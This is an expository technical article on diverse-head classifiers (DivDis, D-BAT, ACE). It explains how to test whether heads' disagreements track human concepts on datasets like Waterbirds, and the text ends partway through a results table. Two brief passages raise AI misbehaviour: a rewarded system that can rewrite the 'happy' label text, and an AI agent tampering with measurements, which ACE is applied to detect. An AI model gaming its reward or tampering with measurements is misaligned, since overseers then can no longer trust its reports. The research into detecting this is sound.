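# Testing whether disagreement between diverse classifier heads tracks human-interpretable concepts

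## Diverse heads and the claim to be tested

A diverse-head classifier is a neural network with a shared body and several output layers, or heads, each of which labels the same input separately. All the heads train on one set of labelled examples, the source data, and predict the same labels there. An extra term in the training objective pushes them to disagree on a second, unlabelled set of inputs, the target data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced this design under the name DivDis. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) proposed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time, and *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) later added a third, ACE. The hope is that each head learns a different human concept, meaning a rule for labelling inputs that a person can state and apply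 to new cases. But the training objective contains no term for human meaning, and heads can satisfy it by disagreeing in ways that match no human concept, so anyone who trains such a network needs a way to tell which has happened.

### Birds on land and water

All three papers run experiments on Waterbirds, a collection of composite photographs. As *Just Train Twice* (2021) recounts, Sagawa and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of one image collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. The label records the bird: seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, all other species as landbirds. The background is either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Background is a spurious attribute here, a property that predicts the label in the source data although the label was never about it. In the training set 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching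 background, while in the validation and test sets each kind divides evenly between the two. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the counts:

| Bird and background | Training images | Validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 |

Lee and colleagues made a harder version, Waterbirds-CC, by deleting the two small groups from the training set. Bird and background match in all 4,555 remaining images, a complete spurious correlation, so the labels are consistent with either one. The validation images, without their labels, serve as target data, and bird and background do not match in half of them. Researchers still use both versions. For example, *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports results with and without the small groups.

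Data of this kind are underspecified. Several rules fit the labels equally well, and the data hold no further evidence for one over another. Lee and colleagues make the idea exact with the $\varepsilon$-optimal set,

$$\mathcal{F}^{\varepsilon} = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} \mid \mathcal{L}(f) \le \varepsilon \},$$

which contains every available classifier $f$ whose expected loss $\mathcal{L}(f)$ on the source distribution is at most $\varepsilon$. On Waterbirds-CC the rule "say waterbird when the background is water" belongs to the set even at $\varepsilon = 0$. On the original training images it fails on 240 of 4,795, so if the loss is simply the share of mistakes, the rule enters at about 0.05.

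More labelled images of the same sort would not help. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) gives a related result for methods that learn from several training environments: if the correlation between the spurious feature and the label is the same in every environment, the intended feature can be impossible to identify even from unlimited data. An ordinary classifier's confidence scores do not reveal the problem either, because a single network tends to learn the simpler rule and its confidence is based on that rule. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) gives a toy example in which a model that has learned the spurious feature also derives its uncertainty from that feature, so it is confident and wrong on some of the inputs where a second reading of the label would matter most.

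### Training the heads

In each training step of DivDis, the program passes a batch of labelled source images and a batch of unlabelled target images through the shared body, which turns each image into a list of numbers. Each head converts that list into a probability of "waterbird". For the source batch, the program computes each head's cross-entropy loss, which is small when the head gives the correct label a high probability. The target batch has no labels, so the program computes a penalty from the heads' predictions alone. It then adds the losses and the penalty and adjusts the weights of the body and heads to make the sum slightly smaller. On Waterbirds-CC, a head that follows the bird and a head that follows the background have equally low source loss, so the penalty can separate the heads without reducing source accuracy. In a two-dimensional toy problem, Lee and colleagues observed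 that both heads first fitted the labels with similar functions and diverged only later.

The penalty in DivDis is mutual information, a measure of how much the answer of one head reveals about the answer of another:

$$I = \sum_{a,b \in \{0,1\}} p(a,b)\, \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p_1(a)\,p_2(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of target inputs on which head 1 predicts $a$ and head 2 predicts $b$, while $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the corresponding shares for each head alone. The program estimates all of these by averaging predicted probabilities over the batch. The sum is zero exactly when the two heads' predictions are statistically independent. Suppose each head labels 50 of 100 target images as waterbirds. If the heads agree on all 100, the mutual information is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If they agree on 50, with 25 images in each of the four combinations, it is 0. If they disagree on all 100, it is 0.69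 again, since each head's prediction still determines the other's. Lee and colleagues chose the measure partly for this last property, because a head that reverses another disagrees with it everywhere while relying on the same features.

A head could also reach zero mutual information by giving every target image the same label. DivDis has an optional second term to prevent this, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p(\hat{y}_i)\,\|\,p(y))$, which grows as the label shares in head $i$'s target predictions move away from a user-set prior $p(y)$. Lee and colleagues suggest using the source data's label shares as the prior when the two datasets should be similar, and they found that the results were not very sensitive to the prior. But one prior cannot suit every concept. In Waterbirds-CC, about 23% of the source labels and about 22% of the validation birds are "waterbird", but half of the validation backgrounds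 are water. With the suggested prior, the term would penalize a head that followed the background perfectly.

D-BAT works image by image. If $p_1(1)$ and $p_2(1)$ are the probabilities that two classifiers give to "waterbird" for one target image, and $p_1(0)$ and $p_2(0)$ those for "landbird", the penalty is

$$-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big).$$

The quantity in brackets is the probability that the two classifiers would disagree if each drew its label at random from its own predicted probabilities. To use invented numbers again, if the classifiers give "waterbird" 0.9 and 0.8, the probability of disagreement is 0.26 and the penalty is 1.35. If the second drops to 0.1, the probability of disagreement rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20. Pagliardini and colleagues apply the penalty to separate networks trained one after the other, not to heads on a shared body. The first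 network learns from the labels alone, then stays fixed while the second learns from both the labels and the penalty. They had found simultaneous training unstable, and it could also lose the simplest solution, which they wanted to keep because nobody knows beforehand which feature is spurious.

The case for the method includes a theorem about inputs with only two binary features, such as colour and shape. Both features equal the label in the source data, and the target data contain only the two mismatched combinations. If the first model follows colour, the second must follow shape to minimize the penalty. The proof is short and correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on there being no other features to follow. The second model has only one way to disagree with the first in this setting, but it would have a great many on photographs of birds.

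ACE leaves most target inputs alone. Two heads can disagree in two directions, (landbird, waterbird) or (waterbird, landbird), and for each target image the program multiplies the heads' probabilities to estimate how likely each direction is. It then picks the top $k$ cases, those where the heads already differ most, and trains the heads to give these opposed labels with confidence. In the formula for two heads, each image $x$ chosen for the first direction adds

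$$-\log p_1(0 \mid x) - \log p_2(1 \mid x),$$

averaged over the chosen images, and the second direction has the mirror image of this term. The other images add nothing, so the heads are free to agree on them. The number $k$ comes from a lower bound that the user sets on the share of target inputs where the two concepts really differ. For a Waterbirds batch of 64 target images, a bound of 0.1 selects 7 and a bound of 0.5 selects 32. Daniels and colleagues raise the bound gradually from zero, so that small accidental differences between the heads can grow into larger ones.

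Daniels and colleagues also give a reason to expect the differences to be meaningful. Confident answers push the boundary between labels into regions with few images. If the boundaries of human concepts also lie in such regions, the heads should match those concepts rather than something between them. The argument depends mostly on this assumption, which they support by appeal to the natural abstractions hypothesis, roughly the conjecture that different learners arrive at similar concepts because the structure of the world favours them.

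### The mix rate

Two concepts that coincide on the source data will give the same label to some target inputs (aligned) and different labels to others (conflicting). Daniels and colleagues call the share of conflicting inputs the mix rate. The DivDis paper uses the similar term "mix ratio" for a property of the source data. Of the 1,199 images in the Waterbirds validation set, 599 are conflicting (466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on land), so the mix rate is 0.50. Outside a benchmark, the mix rate is usually unknown because counting conflicting inputs requires labels for both concepts.

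Each penalty nevertheless presupposes something about it. Daniels and colleagues worked out, for two heads, when a pair that follows the two true concepts attains the lowest possible value of each penalty. For DivDis the concepts must be statistically independent on the target data, which fixes the mix rate at

$$r^{*} = q_1(1-q_2) + (1-q_1)\,q_2,$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the shares of target inputs that the two concepts label 1. With balanced classes $r^{*}$ is 0.5. One balanced concept is in fact enough, which is how Waterbirds qualifies: waterbirds are scarce in the validation set, but the backgrounds divide evenly. In other data the value moves. Daniels and colleagues also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. When they set its mix rate to 0.5, the value that DivDis presupposes was 0.59.

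D-BAT assumes a mix rate of 1, meaning that every target input is conflicting. On Waterbirds, if one classifier followed the bird and the other the background, both perfectly and with full confidence, they would agree on half of the target images, and the penalty on each of those images would be infinite. This may partly explain why Pagliardini and colleagues got their best Waterbirds results with a penalty weight of only $10^{-4}$. ACE is less demanding, because the true pair minimizes its loss at any mix rate at or above the chosen lower bound. If the two directions of disagreement have separate bounds, each direction must also be common enough to meet its own. In tests across six datasets, DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT did best at 1, while ACE with a bound of 0.5 did poorly when the actual rate was lower.

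The same conditions explain a dispute between the two 2022 papers. Pagliardini and colleagues called mutual information the wrong measure of diversity. On a version of the toy problem from the DivDis paper, they fixed one classifier with a horizontal boundary and showed that minimizing mutual information gives the second a diagonal boundary instead of the correct vertical one. But they drew their target points only from the two regions where the horizontal and vertical rules conflict, which makes the mix rate 1. Lee and colleagues had drawn theirs from the whole square, where the mix rate is 0.5 and the two rules are independent. The objection therefore holds for target data in which the rules always conflict, but not for the data that DivDis was developed on.

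Even at a suitable mix rate, the true pair of concepts may not be the only pair that minimizes the penalty. In DivDis, any two independent ways of dividing the target images also reach the minimum if their label shares are acceptable. In D-BAT, the second classifier only has to reverse the first on every target image. With ACE at a bound of 0.1, confident disagreement on roughly 120 of the 1,199 Waterbirds validation images is enough, in any pattern the network can produce while still fitting the source labels. Daniels and colleagues list as one limitation of their method that heads may learn to disagree based on unrelated features. A low penalty is therefore weak evidence that a head has found a concept, since noise, reversed answers, blends of two concepts and reactions to unfamiliar inputs can all lower it.

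### Why the meaning of a disagreement matters

People want diverse heads mainly to warn them that a label has two readings, so that someone can choose between them. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the ACE paper, has developed this idea as "concept extrapolation", which means extending a concept to situations where features that used to occur together no longer do. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he describes a system that earns reward for images labelled "happy". In its training data, every smiling face has the word "happy" written on the picture, and every unsmiling face has the word "sad". Later the system gains the ability to change the text, and unsmiling faces appear with "happy" written on them. Armstrong proposes that the system should then generate several candidates for what the reward could mean. If one candidate depends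 on the expression and another on the text, a person can easily choose between them.

He adds that counting only two candidates is "a human judgment of what features are important". His example is a picture of one handwritten digit above another, where the labelled data always show two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. Yet every curve of every digit predicts the label just as well, so there are hundreds of features and as many ways to extend the label to new pictures. The unlabelled target data narrow these down. If they contain many zeros above ones, the top and bottom digits predict different labels. Digits with mismatched left and right halves would separate other features instead. A poor choice of target data can therefore bring out distinctions that nobody cares about.

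A user can choose a head without understanding any of them. Lee and colleagues rank the target inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, obtain correct labels for the top few, and keep the head that gets most of them right. In one simple benchmark, a single label was enough. This works well for their running example of cows on grass and camels on sand, because anyone can label a picture of a cow in the desert. It is less satisfactory for their medical example. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it, and a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead. A radiologist who finds out that one head follows the drain can reject that head for every future patient. But knowing only that the other head was right on 14 of 16 images (an invented figure) gives the radiologist little idea of how it will classify the next one.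 If neither head follows a concept, the labels only show which one happened to do better on those images.

The claim that diverse heads track human concepts has two parts, which need separate evidence. The first is that each head follows a concept a person can state. This means someone can write down a rule, such as "the background is water", that predicts the head's answers on target inputs not used to write the rule. The second is that the source data support this concept as a reading of the label, meaning that the same rule reproduces the source labels with few or no exceptions. A head can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Suppose its target answers match the rule "the picture is dark", but dark pictures are as common among landbirds as among waterbirds in the source data. The rule is easy to state, but it can't be what the labels mean, and the head must be using something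 else on the source images. Support from the source data also does not single out one wording of a concept. Every land background in Waterbirds is a forest, so "land" and "forest" describe a background head equally well, and separating them would require an image of some other kind of land, such as a desert.

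## Ruling out noise, inversion, blending and novelty

If two heads label every source image correctly but disagree on half of the target images, they may be using two different concepts. But one head may instead be making arbitrary predictions on unlabeled images (noise), reversing the other's predictions (inversion), using a mixture of two concepts that matches neither (blending), or responding to something absent from the source data (novelty). A user can check for each of these without annotating any attributes, though none of the checks is conclusive.

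### Arbitrary labels

A large neural network can fit the source labels and still produce almost any pattern of answers on the target images. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses this flexibility to show that diversity alone guarantees little. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning unlike the training data.) According to its Proposition 2, there are $2N-1$ ways to label $N$ target inputs such that any two labellings agree on at most half of the inputs and none matches the true labels on more than half. With 1,024 target images, there could in principle be 2,047 heads where every pair disagrees on at least half of the images and no head is more accurate than random guessing.

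The proof uses the Hadamard code, a list of $2N$ binary strings of length $N$ in which any two differ in at least half of their positions. For four inputs, the list is 0000, 0101, 0011, 0110 and their complements 1111, 1010, 1100, 1001. If the true labels are 0110, the other seven strings are the seven bad heads. Six of them match the truth in two positions, and 1001 matches it in none. If the true labels are 0010, flipping the second digit of every string puts 0010 on the list without changing how many positions any two strings differ in. Such a list exists only for some values of $N$, including every power of two. The proposition omits this condition and is false for three inputs, but this doesn't affect the argument.

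The proposition shows only that such heads exist, and training may never produce them. Networks trained by gradient descent favour some functions over others, a preference called inductive bias. Benoit and colleagues tested whether the preference survives the diversity penalty. Their measure, the agreement score, starts from a labelling $h$ of some training inputs. Two new networks, $g_1$ and $g_2$, learn this labelling from different random starting weights, and the score is the share of unseen inputs on which they give the same answer:

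$$\mathrm{AS}(h) = P\big(g_1(x) = g_2(x)\big).$$

The score is high when the labels follow a pattern that networks of this kind learn easily, because both networks learn it. If the labels are arbitrary, each network classifies the unseen inputs in its own way.

For one test, Benoit and colleagues divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into two groups of five and used the group as the label. They selected source images on which this label coincided completely with a spurious labelling, and target images with a mix rate of 0.5. For another test they used Waterbirds. In both they trained the networks from scratch, and they compared the labellings that D-BAT and DivDis produced with the intended labels and with random ones:

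| Labelling | CIFAR-10: agreement score | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Waterbirds: agreement score | Waterbirds: accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended labels | 0.83 | 100% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Correct on source, random elsewhere | 0.63 | 50% | 0.55 | 50% |
| D-BAT | 0.82 | 60.1% | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| DivDis | 0.81 | 57.3% | 0.91 | 28.9% |

The agreement scores are a good reply to Proposition 2, because the labellings from both methods are about as easy to learn as the intended one and clearly not random. But the accuracies show that the heads mostly found a different pattern from the intended one. When Benoit and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, DivDis's accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group rose from 28.9% to 81.3%, while its agreement score fell from 0.91 to 0.86. A high score is therefore evidence against noise,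 but it is almost no help in telling whether a head classifies images by the bird.

Adding heads did not help much either. On Waterbirds-CC, using the second-best of the pretrained networks tested with DivDis, the best of two heads got 49.4% accuracy on the worst group and the best of five got 48.4%.

### The noise floor

The agreement score applies to a labelling that training has already produced. A user can also measure the noise floor, which is how much the training makes heads disagree when there is no second concept to find.

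Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, measured something very similar for a different purpose. They tested whether a batch of new inputs, such as scans from another hospital, differed from a classifier's training data (the source data) in a way that made its answers unreliable. They train a second classifier $g$, which they call a constrained disagreement classifier, on the same source labels as the original classifier $f$, and also reward it for disagreeing with $f$ on the new inputs. With two labels, the added loss for each new input is $-\log$ of the probability that $g$ gives to the label $f$ did not choose. They multiply this loss by $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of new inputs, so that disagreeing on all $n$ counts slightly less than getting one more source example right. This should make $g$ disagree only where doing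 so does not reduce its accuracy on the source data. They train up to five such classifiers in a row, each working only on the inputs where no earlier one has disagreed with $f$, and record the share of inputs on which at least one disagrees.

This share needs a baseline, because a flexible classifier can learn to disagree on any sample. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure 100 times on random samples of unseen source data, each the same size as the new batch. They report a shift if the new batch's share exceeds the 95th percentile of the shares from these rounds. The test detected the difference between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, a later dataset made to resemble it, in 83% of trials with batches of 50 images and 37% with batches of ten.

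For diverse heads the procedure carries over almost unchanged:

1. Set aside source images that the heads will not learn labels from.
2. Train new heads with the same penalty, penalty weight and number of steps, using the reserved images in place of the target data.
3. Repeat this with other samples and random seeds, and record how often the heads disagree each time.
4. Compare the disagreement on the real target data with the 95th percentile of these runs.

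When the spurious correlation is complete, the concepts agree on every reserved image, so heads that each followed a different concept would agree there too. Any disagreement must therefore come from the penalty acting on a flexible network.

The result depends on how long training lasts. Ginsberg and colleagues found that the gap between shifted and unshifted data was largest after about 50 training batches. With more training, the classifiers eventually disagreed with $f$ on nearly everything in both samples. Lee and colleagues state that DivDis will not produce diverse heads when only one function fits the source data, but a network that can memorize its target images may produce them anyway. If the noise floor is close to the disagreement rate on the real target data, that rate is not evidence of anything, and the user should shorten training or weaken the penalty.

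It also helps to keep some target images out of training and measure disagreement on those. If the heads disagree on the images used for the penalty but hardly at all on the held-out ones, the network has memorized its answers. But disagreement on the held-out images does not make a head meaningful. When Daniels and colleagues chose among D-BAT models by their total loss on held-out data, which includes the disagreement penalty, the chosen models did extremely poorly on Waterbirds. They suspect that D-BAT can overfit to its disagreement loss.

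### Reversed answers and blended concepts

In inversion, one head reverses another's answers. Lee and colleagues had this case in mind when they chose mutual information. A head that also reversed the answers on the source data would get every source label wrong, so checking source accuracy rules this out. To keep its source accuracy, the head would have to tell target images from source images and reverse its answers only on the target. This is difficult in Waterbirds because half of the target images have matching birds and backgrounds and look just like source images.

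At a mix rate of 1, every target image shows a bird on the wrong background, so labeling by background gives the same result as reversing the bird label on every image. No statistic computed from these images can separate the two. A user would need aligned images, where bird and background match, collected in the same way as the target data, for example new photographs of waterbirds on water. A background head would agree with the bird head on these images, while a head that reverses the bird label on all images collected this way would disagree.

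Benoit and colleagues studied a task in which inversion and blending are both easy to see. The inputs are points in a square, with $x_1$ (left to right) and $x_2$ (bottom to top) each running from $-1$ to $1$. The intended concept is "right of centre" and the spurious one is "below centre". Source points come only from the top-left and bottom-right quarters, where the concepts agree. Every classifier's boundary is a straight line through the centre. The first classifier follows the spurious concept, so its boundary is horizontal. In Proposition 1, Benoit and colleagues work out where the second boundary should go.

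For D-BAT at a mix rate of 0.5, the stated solution is the exact reverse of the first classifier. This can't describe a diverse head, because the first classifier labels every source point correctly and its reverse gets them all wrong. Benoit and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that this solution violates the source loss. They argue that if classifiers output only probabilities of 0 and 1, any agreement on a target point makes the D-BAT penalty infinite. But under the same assumption, a wrong source label also makes the cross-entropy loss infinite, so the argument doesn't show which is worse. In practice, a heavy penalty did produce reversed classifiers, and a small neural network used in place of the straight lines also misclassified training points. The finding therefore applies to penalties strong enough to override the labels.

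The result for DivDis is more troubling, because the second classifier fits the source data perfectly. Here Benoit and colleagues used a variant, DivDis-Seq, that trains the classifiers one after the other. At a mix rate of 1, the second boundary lies at 45 degrees, halfway between the two concepts, as in Pagliardini and colleagues' objection to mutual information. The diagonal classifier disagrees with the first on exactly half of the target points, so their mutual information is zero, but it also disagrees with the intended concept on half of them. For mix rates $r$ from 0.5 to 1, the angle in the proof becomes

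$$\beta = 90^\circ - \arctan\!\left(2 - \frac{1}{r}\right).$$

At a mix rate of 0.75 the boundary lies at about 56 degrees, and it becomes vertical, as the intended concept requires, only at 0.5. This is because the second classifier has to disagree with the first on half of the target points. If the mix rate $r$, the fraction of target points that are conflicting, is above 0.5, the remaining $r - 0.5$ must get the spurious label. At a mix rate of 0.75 this is a quarter of the target data.

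The proof does not cover the original DivDis, which trains its heads together, but in experiments DivDis also missed the intended concept at a mix rate of 1 and found both concepts at 0.5. Lee and colleagues had already trained 20 heads on a similar task, and the heads spread over all the straight boundaries that fit the source data, including the diagonal. This is good coverage of the possible functions, as they say, but most of the 20 heads follow neither of the two concepts that a person would name.

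A head that assigns probabilities near 0.5 to many target inputs may be a blend. Daniels and colleagues use a version of the square in which the points form a tight cluster in the middle of each quarter. A diagonal boundary would cut through two of the clusters, leaving many points with probabilities near 0.5, while a vertical boundary would pass through empty space. The check fails when the data have no gaps, because the correct boundary then also runs through crowded regions.

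ACE's lower bound on disagreement offers another check. On the evenly filled square at a mix rate of 1, the diagonal classifier satisfies any bound up to 0.5. At a bound of 0.8, its boundary has to steepen to at least 68 degrees, whereas a vertical boundary satisfies every bound up to 1 without moving. A user can therefore retrain with increasing bounds and see whether a head's answers keep changing. Once the bound exceeds the true mix rate, even a pair of perfect concept heads must change, so the user has to detect when the bound passes that point. Daniels and colleagues suggest watching for a rise in the loss on held-out data. They found this a very strong signal on synthetic images and a moderately strong one on realistic photographs, though they chose their threshold knowing the true mix rate.

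### Reactions to unfamiliar inputs

A novelty head can pass all of these checks. In an invented example, there are 1,000 target images, 250 for each combination of bird and background, and half of the images in each combination are bright. As in Waterbirds-CC, every source image shows a bird on its matching background. No source image is bright. Head A follows the bird, and head B follows the background. Head C follows the bird but reverses its answer when the image is bright.

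| Target images | Number | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water, not bright | 125 | water | water | water |
| Waterbird on water, bright | 125 | water | water | land |
| Waterbird on land, not bright | 125 | water | land | water |
| Waterbird on land, bright | 125 | water | land | land |
| Landbird on land, not bright | 125 | land | land | land |
| Landbird on land, bright | 125 | land | land | water |
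| Landbird on water, not bright | 125 | land | water | land |
| Landbird on water, bright | 125 | land | water | water |

(Here "water" and "land" stand for the labels "waterbird" and "landbird".) All three heads fit the source data perfectly. Head B disagrees with head A on the 500 images where bird and background conflict, and head C disagrees with head A on the 500 bright images. In both pairs, each of the four combinations of answers occurs 250 times, so the mutual information is exactly zero. Each head also labels half of the images as waterbirds, so DivDis's term for label shares doesn't distinguish head B from head C. D-BAT and ACE also score heads B and C equally, because both heads have the same number and kind of disagreements with head A. Heads B and C have zero mutual information with each other too, and DivDis with three heads could produce all three at once.

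Head C also clears the noise floor. The reserved source images are never bright and never have mismatched backgrounds, so training on them can use neither. Clearing the floor shows that the target data contain something the source data lack, but does not show whether it is brightness or mismatched backgrounds. In a real case, Ginsberg and colleagues trained a classifier only on photographs of light-skinned celebrities, and their test quickly raised an alarm when it received photographs of people with other skin tones. Skin tone could not be a second reading of the training labels, because all the training images showed light skin.

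A second concept must also fit the source labels, which suggests a way to separate heads B and C. The feature behind a head's disagreements should predict those labels on its own, without the first concept. The test uses only the target images that head A calls waterbirds, which head B divides by background and head C by brightness. For each division, a new classifier learns to reproduce it and is then run on the source images. The classifier trained on head B's division detects backgrounds, which predict every source label. The one trained on head C's division detects brightness and gives every source image the same label.

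The result would be less clear on real photographs. The new classifier was trained on almost no landbirds, so its predictions for them could be unpredictable, and the test is worth repeating with the images that head A classifies as landbirds. A good match with the source labels is much stronger evidence than a poor one, since a poor match may only mean that the new classifier generalizes badly. Even a good match does not rule out blending, because the diagonal classifier in the square would also pass.

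Daniels and colleagues list disagreement over unrelated features as a limitation, and it seems likely to arise in one of their experiments. They applied ACE to measurement tampering detection, in which a model must tell whether measurements report a real outcome or an AI agent has interfered with them. The trusted examples in the source data are consistently easier than the untrusted ones. Daniels and colleagues note that this difference in difficulty may cause heads to disagree on examples where the two concepts agree, much as brightness does above.

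One proposed remedy is to penalize differences between the shared body's representations of source and target data. Heads that receive no information about brightness cannot react to it. But the penalty can remove too much. In Waterbirds-CC, bird and background always match in the source data and often conflict in the target data, so any representation that keeps both features will differ between the two datasets. Removing every difference would also remove the information that lets one head follow the bird and another the background.

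### Repeating the training

A user can run all the checks so far on one trained network, or on a few trained for comparison. Repeating the original training on the same data with different random seeds is also worthwhile. The seeds change the starting weights and the order of the images. If the heads disagree on different target images each time, a user should hesitate to explain any one of the patterns of disagreement.

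Head numbering is arbitrary, so head 1 in one run may correspond to head 2 in the next. Matching the heads means computing how often each head in the first run agrees with each head in the second on held-out target images, then choosing the pairing with the highest total agreement. With two heads there are only two possible pairings, and with more heads a standard assignment algorithm finds the best one. Choosing the best pairing raises the agreement a little even for random heads, so the comparison needs a baseline of random heads matched the same way.

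One simple way to compare the disagreement sets directly is then to divide the number of images in both sets by the number in at least one. Identical sets score 1. Two unrelated sets that each contain a share $d$ of the images score about $d/(2-d)$, which is 0.33 when the heads disagree on half of the target data and 0.05 when they disagree on a tenth. A score of 0.33 is therefore good evidence that the sets are related if the heads disagree on a tenth of the data, but no evidence if they disagree on half.

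Averages over many runs can mislead. Suppose that in ten runs on the bright-image data, six find heads A and B and four find heads A and C. Two runs of the same kind have identical disagreement sets and score 1, while two runs of different kinds share 250 images out of 750 and score 0.33. The average over all pairs is 0.64, which looks like moderate stability, even though each run found one of two clear patterns. Listing the score for every pair would show this.

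Published results suggest that the seed can matter a great deal. When Benoit and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds-CC with SwAV pretraining, worst-group accuracy averaged 20.4% over three seeds with a standard deviation of 16.9 points, so different seeds had evidently led to quite different functions. With standard ImageNet pretraining, the average was 70.5% and the standard deviation was 4.7 points.

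A disagreement set that recurs in every run may still mean nothing to people. In the bright-image example, a network that detects brightness more easily than backgrounds might find head C every time. Disagreements can also recur because some images are hard to classify. As Ginsberg and colleagues added more constrained disagreement classifiers, accuracy rose on the images where all of them still agreed, which suggests that the early disagreements fell on images that $f$ was getting wrong. If blurred or crowded pictures are hard for every network, they will appear in every disagreement set without sharing any concept that explains the labels.

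The inductive bias that answers Proposition 2 also produces stable but meaningless differences. Benoit and colleagues build on work by Atanov and colleagues, who searched directly for labellings of CIFAR-10 with high agreement scores. They found many that differed both from each other and from human categories. Networks learn these labellings reliably, and will even learn them instead of the intended one. Atanov and colleagues selected training images on which such a labelling matched the true labels and test images on which it was reversed, and accuracy fell from about 80% to about 20%.

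Different network designs tend to learn different labellings. Benoit and colleagues took one labelling that suited a simple multilayer network and another that suited ResNet18, an image network, and chose source images on which both matched the intended labels. They then trained D-BAT with each design, using the same source images but two different sets of target data. In the first set, the intended labels always conflicted with the first labelling, and the second classifier reached 89.2% accuracy with the simple network and 56.7% with ResNet18. In the other set, the intended labels conflicted with the second labelling instead, and the figures were 55.4% and 77.0%. Retraining with new seeds would not have shown how much the result depended on the network design, so a user who finds a stable disagreement set should also try to reproduce it with a different kind of network. A pattern that reappears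 is less likely to be a peculiarity of one design, though it could still reflect how hard or bright the images are.

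## Scoring each head against annotated attributes

A pattern of disagreement can recur across seeds and network designs and still have no obvious meaning. If people have annotated the target images, for example by recording whether each background is land or water, a user can check whether a head's answers match an annotated attribute. The evidence for DivDis and ACE comes mainly from such comparisons. These comparisons are easy to run, but a single accuracy figure can leave out a lot of information.

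### Tabulating the answers

The user draws a random sample of target images that were not used in training, and annotators record each attribute. The user sorts the sample into cells, one for each combination of attribute values, and calculates how often each head predicts "waterbird" in each cell. The table below shows these rates for five rules that a head might follow on the Waterbirds validation images, with the number of images in brackets. The rates are calculated rather than measured.

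| Rule | Landbird on land (467) | Landbird on water (466) | Waterbird on land (133) | Waterbird on water (133) | Accuracy on bird | Accuracy on background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Background | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Both (waterbird and water) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 89% | 61% |
| Either (waterbird or water) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 61% | 89% |
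| Coin toss when they conflict | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% |

All five rules fit the source data of Waterbirds-CC perfectly. If one head followed the "both" rule and the other the "either" rule, the best match would be 89% for the bird and 89% for the background. The cells would show that training had not separated the concepts, because the "both" head classifies every waterbird on land as a landbird, but someone who saw only the two averages could easily conclude otherwise.

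To match two heads to two attributes, the user then adds up the accuracies for each of the two possible pairings and keeps the pairing with the higher total. It is safer to choose the pairing on one half of the sample and report accuracies on the other.

Lee and colleagues used a looser rule when they tested whether DivDis could find more than two concepts. Their inputs were collages of four small images: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and an object (a car or a truck, say). Any of the four predicted the label perfectly in the source data. On test collages where the four were independent, they reported the accuracy of whichever head matched each block best:

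| | Digit | House number | Clothing | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis, two heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis, four heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Under this rule, one head can be the best match for several attributes, and this evidently happened when there were two heads. A head that agrees with the digit on 98.1% of collages can match the house number on at most 51.9%. If the figures come from one trained network, the 66.5% and the 62.5% must therefore both belong to the other head, which was using some mixture of house number and clothing.

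Each block is only 8 by 8 pixels, and even the upper bound for the object is 68.7%. The four-head result of 53.4% is still poor, since it is only 3.4 points above guessing, while the bound is 18.7 points above.

### Aligned images inflate the score

On aligned images, a correct answer counts as a match for both bird and background. Only the conflicting images can separate the two. Let $r$ be the mix rate, $a$ a head's accuracy on aligned images, and $b$ the share of conflicting images on which it agrees with the background. Then

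$$\text{background accuracy} = (1-r)\,a + r\,b,$$

$$\text{bird accuracy} = (1-r)\,a + r\,(1-b).$$

At a mix rate of 0.1, a head that follows only the bird has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, where $b$ is background accuracy on the conflicting images. The head still scores 90% on background without using the background. Reporting $b$ separately is therefore better, preferably for each conflicting cell, since the "either" rule has a $b$ of 78% overall but 0% on waterbirds on land.

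This takes a lot of annotation. At a mix rate of 0.1, a random sample of 200 images contains about 20 conflicting ones, so the standard error of $b$ can be as large as 11 points. Getting 100 conflicting images would take about 1,000 annotations. Annotators can save effort by oversampling images on which the heads disagree, but they also need some on which the heads agree, because both heads may make the same mistake on a conflicting image.

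Unequal label frequencies cause a similar problem. A head that always predicts "landbird" is 78% accurate on bird type in the Waterbirds validation set. Averaging its accuracies on landbirds and waterbirds with equal weight lowers this to 50%.

### Results for ACE, DivDis and D-BAT

Daniels and colleagues scored heads on six datasets in which two concepts agreed on every source example:

| Dataset | Intended concept | Other concept |
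|---|---|---|
| Toy grid | Horizontal position | Vertical position |
| FashionMNIST-MNIST | Top or bottom (clothing) | Digit 0 or 1 |
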